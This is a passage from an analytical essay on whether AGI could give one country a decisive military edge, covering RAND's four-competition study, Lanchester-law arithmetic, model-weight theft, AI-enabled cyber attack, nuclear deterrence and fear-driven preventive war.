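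Some inventions would skip most of the steps in the table. New software for missiles and sensors already in service needs no factory, and neither did the new depth-charge setting that Williams recommended in 1941. The owner of an AGI would probably get their first military gains from inventions like these.

### The limits of a perfect general

Weisiger expects that even a perfect intelligence would lose fairly often in war, because enemies can make themselves unpredictable. If a general has two river crossings to guard and only one reserve force, an AGI that could predict his choice would always attack the other crossing. But if he tosses a coin in private, the AGI will run into the reserve half the time, however clever it is. The drawback for the general is that the coin will sometimes send the reserve to the less important crossing.

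A good defence also inflicts heavy losses even on an attacker who understands it. Weisiger is thinking of something close to Biddle's modern system, in which dispersed and hidden troops give up ground to gain time. An AGI with excellent simulations might find the way through with the fewest losses, but he thinks those losses would still be heavy.

He accepts that drone swarms or sensors that left nowhere to hide could change this. But in Ukraine, each innovation has led to countermeasures, and any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target. Modern firepower would destroy many of these systems, so an army would need constant replacements. The speed of its factories would then limit what it gained from AGI.

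This argument is persuasive for armies with roughly equal technology. It's weaker against someone like Aschenbrenner, who expects a gap of decades. The Ukrainians and Russians could counter each other's drones quickly because both understood how they worked. The Ndebele had found a good way to counter the machine gun by 1896, but they had already lost their kingdom in 1893.

### RAND's four competitions

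A more systematic study came out in January. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, and six co-authors at RAND broke warfare down into four contests. They asked how each would change if AI removed human brainpower as a bottleneck. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* lists their main findings, which they call preliminary:

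| Contest | Expected effect of AI |
|---|---|
| Quantity or quality | Quantity gains, because cheap uncrewed weapons become more capable |
| Hiding or finding | Both improve, so neither side wins for good |
| Centralised or decentralised command | A mixture remains best |
| Cyber attack or defence | Defence gains in the long term, but attackers still sometimes get in |

The result on quantity uses the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition that dates from the First World War. If every aircraft can shoot at every enemy aircraft, doubling your numbers doubles the fire you deliver and halves the share of enemy fire each of your aircraft receives. A force's strength is therefore its quality times the square of its numbers.

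ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* gives an example in which 300 robot fighters, each able to destroy nine enemies for every one lost, face 950 cheaper drones. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. In the model, the drones win with about 300 left.

Cost makes this worse for the side that chose quality. The RAND team estimates that China's J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robot fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. A J-20 would have to be about 22 times as good (4.7 squared) to be worth the money. Robot fighters need no pilots, and an air force could store them for years like missiles, which would remove much of the training time in the first table.

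The model is crude because real aircraft arrive in groups, run out of missiles and can't all shoot at once, which reduces the advantage of numbers. The bigger problem is the nine-to-one ratio. The RAND team estimates that the Me 262 had this advantage over the P-51, and suggests it is probably about as good as any side can get against a sophisticated peer. People who think AGI would be different expect it to exceed limits like this. An enemy would need ten times the numbers to overcome a hundred-to-one advantage, and the AGI's owner could presumably build in quantity too.

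The RAND team expects AI to help find hidden forces by combining satellite images, radio intercepts and radar much faster than people can. It also expects "fog of war machines" to help hide forces by coordinating decoys and fake radio traffic and moving troops when no satellite is overhead. The team points out that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. But approximate answers may be good enough, as they are for delivery companies, which plan routes every day even though finding the shortest one is also NP-hard.

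The better argument is that no computer can analyse information it doesn't have. If 100 vehicles look identical to every sensor and ten of them carry missiles, the attacker has to hit all 100. The team also expects commanders to keep setting goals and letting local units choose how to reach them, because headquarters and units at the front each know things the other doesn't.

The RAND team advises the United States to plan for enemies who adapt, and not to count on gaining an unassailable lead by being first. That is sensible advice for a military budget, whether or not AGI eventually produces such a lead.

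### Stealing, copying and countering the AI

A rival could steal the AI itself. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes each, and Chinese hackers once took about 50 terabytes from the Pentagon. Tacit knowledge protects a stealth fighter much better than it would protect a model, because a stolen model should work as well for the thief as for the owner if the thief has enough chips.

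A rival may not need to steal a model, because some companies, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that the best of these were about three months behind the best closed models on average. But if the leader's research ran at ten times the normal speed, it would make 30 months of ordinary progress in those three months while its rival made three, a gap of 27 months.

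That estimate uses benchmark scores, and the lag could be longer for difficult practical work. It could also grow, because developers learn a lot from their competitors' published models and products, and a government that thought it had a decisive AI would probably hide it.

A rival with a slightly worse AI could use it mainly to find countermeasures, which are often simpler than the weapon; a fishing net, for example, can stop a drone. The rival could also attack the leader's AI. RAND Europe's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) studies attacks that disrupt or manipulate military AI systems, and warns that such attacks could undermine strategic stability. According to the Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, an enemy could target the data, algorithms or computing power through hacking, physical attack or electromagnetic interference.

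Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should prepare to face rapid invention by a rival, whoever wins the race to AGI. They recommend making its AI industry more resilient and developing counters to a rival's fast-changing forces.

### Cyber attack

Cyber attack is the hardest case for sceptics because it avoids most of the slow steps. An AI could write a program, test it on a copy of the target's software and run thousands of copies on the same day. Even Weisiger thinks cyber attack is the area where AGI would most plausibly do much better than people.

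AI systems are already improving quickly at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in 2026 that they could carry out longer and longer hacking tasks without help.

But breaking into a test network is much easier than disabling a state. Test networks often have a known way in and nobody on duty to notice the attack, unplug the machines and restore a backup. To disable a state, an attacker would have to break into thousands of separately run systems at about the same time and keep them down long enough for an army to benefit.

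Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that past cyber operations had mostly limited effects because attackers could not confidently predict the results, secrecy rules got in the way, and there were too few experts to run sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He expects AI to expand what cyber attacks can do, mainly by easing the shortage of experts. But their effects may remain hard to predict, and a general can't easily plan an invasion around a blackout that might last an hour or a month.

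In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine after spending months inside the power companies' networks. Engineers went to the substations and restored the supply by hand within about six hours. Weisiger points out that Russia has had every incentive to use its full cyber arsenal in the current war but has not disabled Ukrainian society.

An attack could do far more damage if many systems shared the same flaw. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. Most of the computers were working again within about a week, but CrowdStrike helped its customers fix them, whereas an attacker would try to stop the repairs.

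Weisiger's and Fearon's arguments rely heavily on air gaps, which keep the most important computers disconnected from outside networks. Weisiger thinks an AGI would have no reliable way around one. But Stuxnet, a malicious program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, reached an isolated Iranian nuclear plant, probably on a USB stick, and wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges. Air gaps make an attack slower and less certain, but not impossible.

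The RAND team's optimism about cyber defence depends on AI writing software with fewer flaws. Replacing the software that countries use now would take years, and the leader in AI could exploit its flaws in the meantime. An AI that guards a network could also become a target, since anyone who took control of it would control the network. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, takes an intermediate view in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. He thinks the first country to exploit AI for cyber operations would gain a significant but temporary advantage.

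A brief advantage could still matter if combined with an ordinary attack. Fearon accepts that a country could fight much more effectively, at least for a while, if its AGI disabled the enemy's communications and sensors and found every intrusion in the country's own. He doesn't know if this is realistic. He thinks that if both sides had good cyber weapons, war might even become slightly less likely, because neither could trust its own equipment enough to start a complicated operation.

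### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Fearon's main argument is that AGI would leave the great powers unable to conquer one another. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army, which was usually necessary before. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. On this view, it wouldn't matter much if AGI made one country vastly richer and better armed. To conquer a nuclear power, that country would need either a first strike that destroyed almost all of the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

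Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably make a successful first strike possible. He suggests that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, that huge numbers of tiny drones could sabotage nuclear forces, and that missile defence could improve dramatically. The undersea sensing that Pruet and colleagues imagine would help find the submarines.

The arithmetic supports Fearon's argument. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the chances are independent, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one survives, possibly carrying dozens of warheads. A defence that stops 99 per cent of 500 warheads lets five through. Nobody can rehearse such an attack against the real enemy, so the leader who ordered it would have to trust an untested estimate.

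The other side would also respond. It could build decoys, keep bombers in the air, and send orders using printed tables of random codes. Fearon links Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, to its worries about American missile defence. He also reports a suggestion that if the oceans became transparent, countries could keep missile submarines in large lakes, such as Superior or Baikal. In the extreme case, a country could preserve deterrence by smuggling small nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities, which would be terrifying but hard to rule out.

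The weakest point in the argument is that many of these responses take time. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and usually has only one on patrol, so a sudden advance in detection could leave it exposed for years. Weisiger says deterrence will hold in a world where hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them, but whether hiding will be easier is what is in dispute. The support from RAND is also less independent than it looks, because Fearon relies on a book by Edward Geist, who co-wrote the study of the four competitions.

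Still, an attacker would need almost everything to go right, because a few surviving weapons would be enough for the defender to retaliate. Rapid invention alone would therefore probably not let one nuclear power conquer another, at least until an AI could find nearly all of the enemy's weapons and keep finding them as the enemy adapted.

Rapid invention might allow a country to win a smaller war. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid the side with the better army. The United States would presumably accept less risk for Taiwan than for California. Fearon thinks better AI targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A successful attack would be a major defeat for the United States, but not a conquest of it.

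### Attacking out of fear

An AGI weapon could cause a war even if it would never have worked. Karl Mueller, who co-wrote both RAND strategies above and contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes between what AGI can do and what leaders believe it can do. A government that thinks a rival will soon be able to disarm it may attack first, even if engineers would consider the threat a fantasy. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, has the same worry.

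The concern is older than today's AI models. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported that experts convened by RAND had warned that AI and more sensors could convince countries that their nuclear forces were vulnerable and push them into drastic steps. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, because few leaders would find the gains worth the risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

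Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI when nobody knows how much progress others have made, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed leads developers to neglect safety and security. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, and governments that expect a decisive advantage have a strong reason to keep their work secret.

Mueller writes that a country could discourage attacks on its AGI development by protecting and hiding its AI facilities, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring its rival by being transparent or sharing technology. These approaches can conflict, since hidden facilities are likely to alarm a rival that is already nervous. Threats of retaliation also work poorly against hacking, sabotage and assassination, because the victim may not be able to prove who was responsible.

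In 1909 Britain overestimated how many dreadnoughts Germany would have and ordered eight more ships in response. A government that made the same mistake about a rival's AGI might believe it had only months to act, which is too little time to build much.
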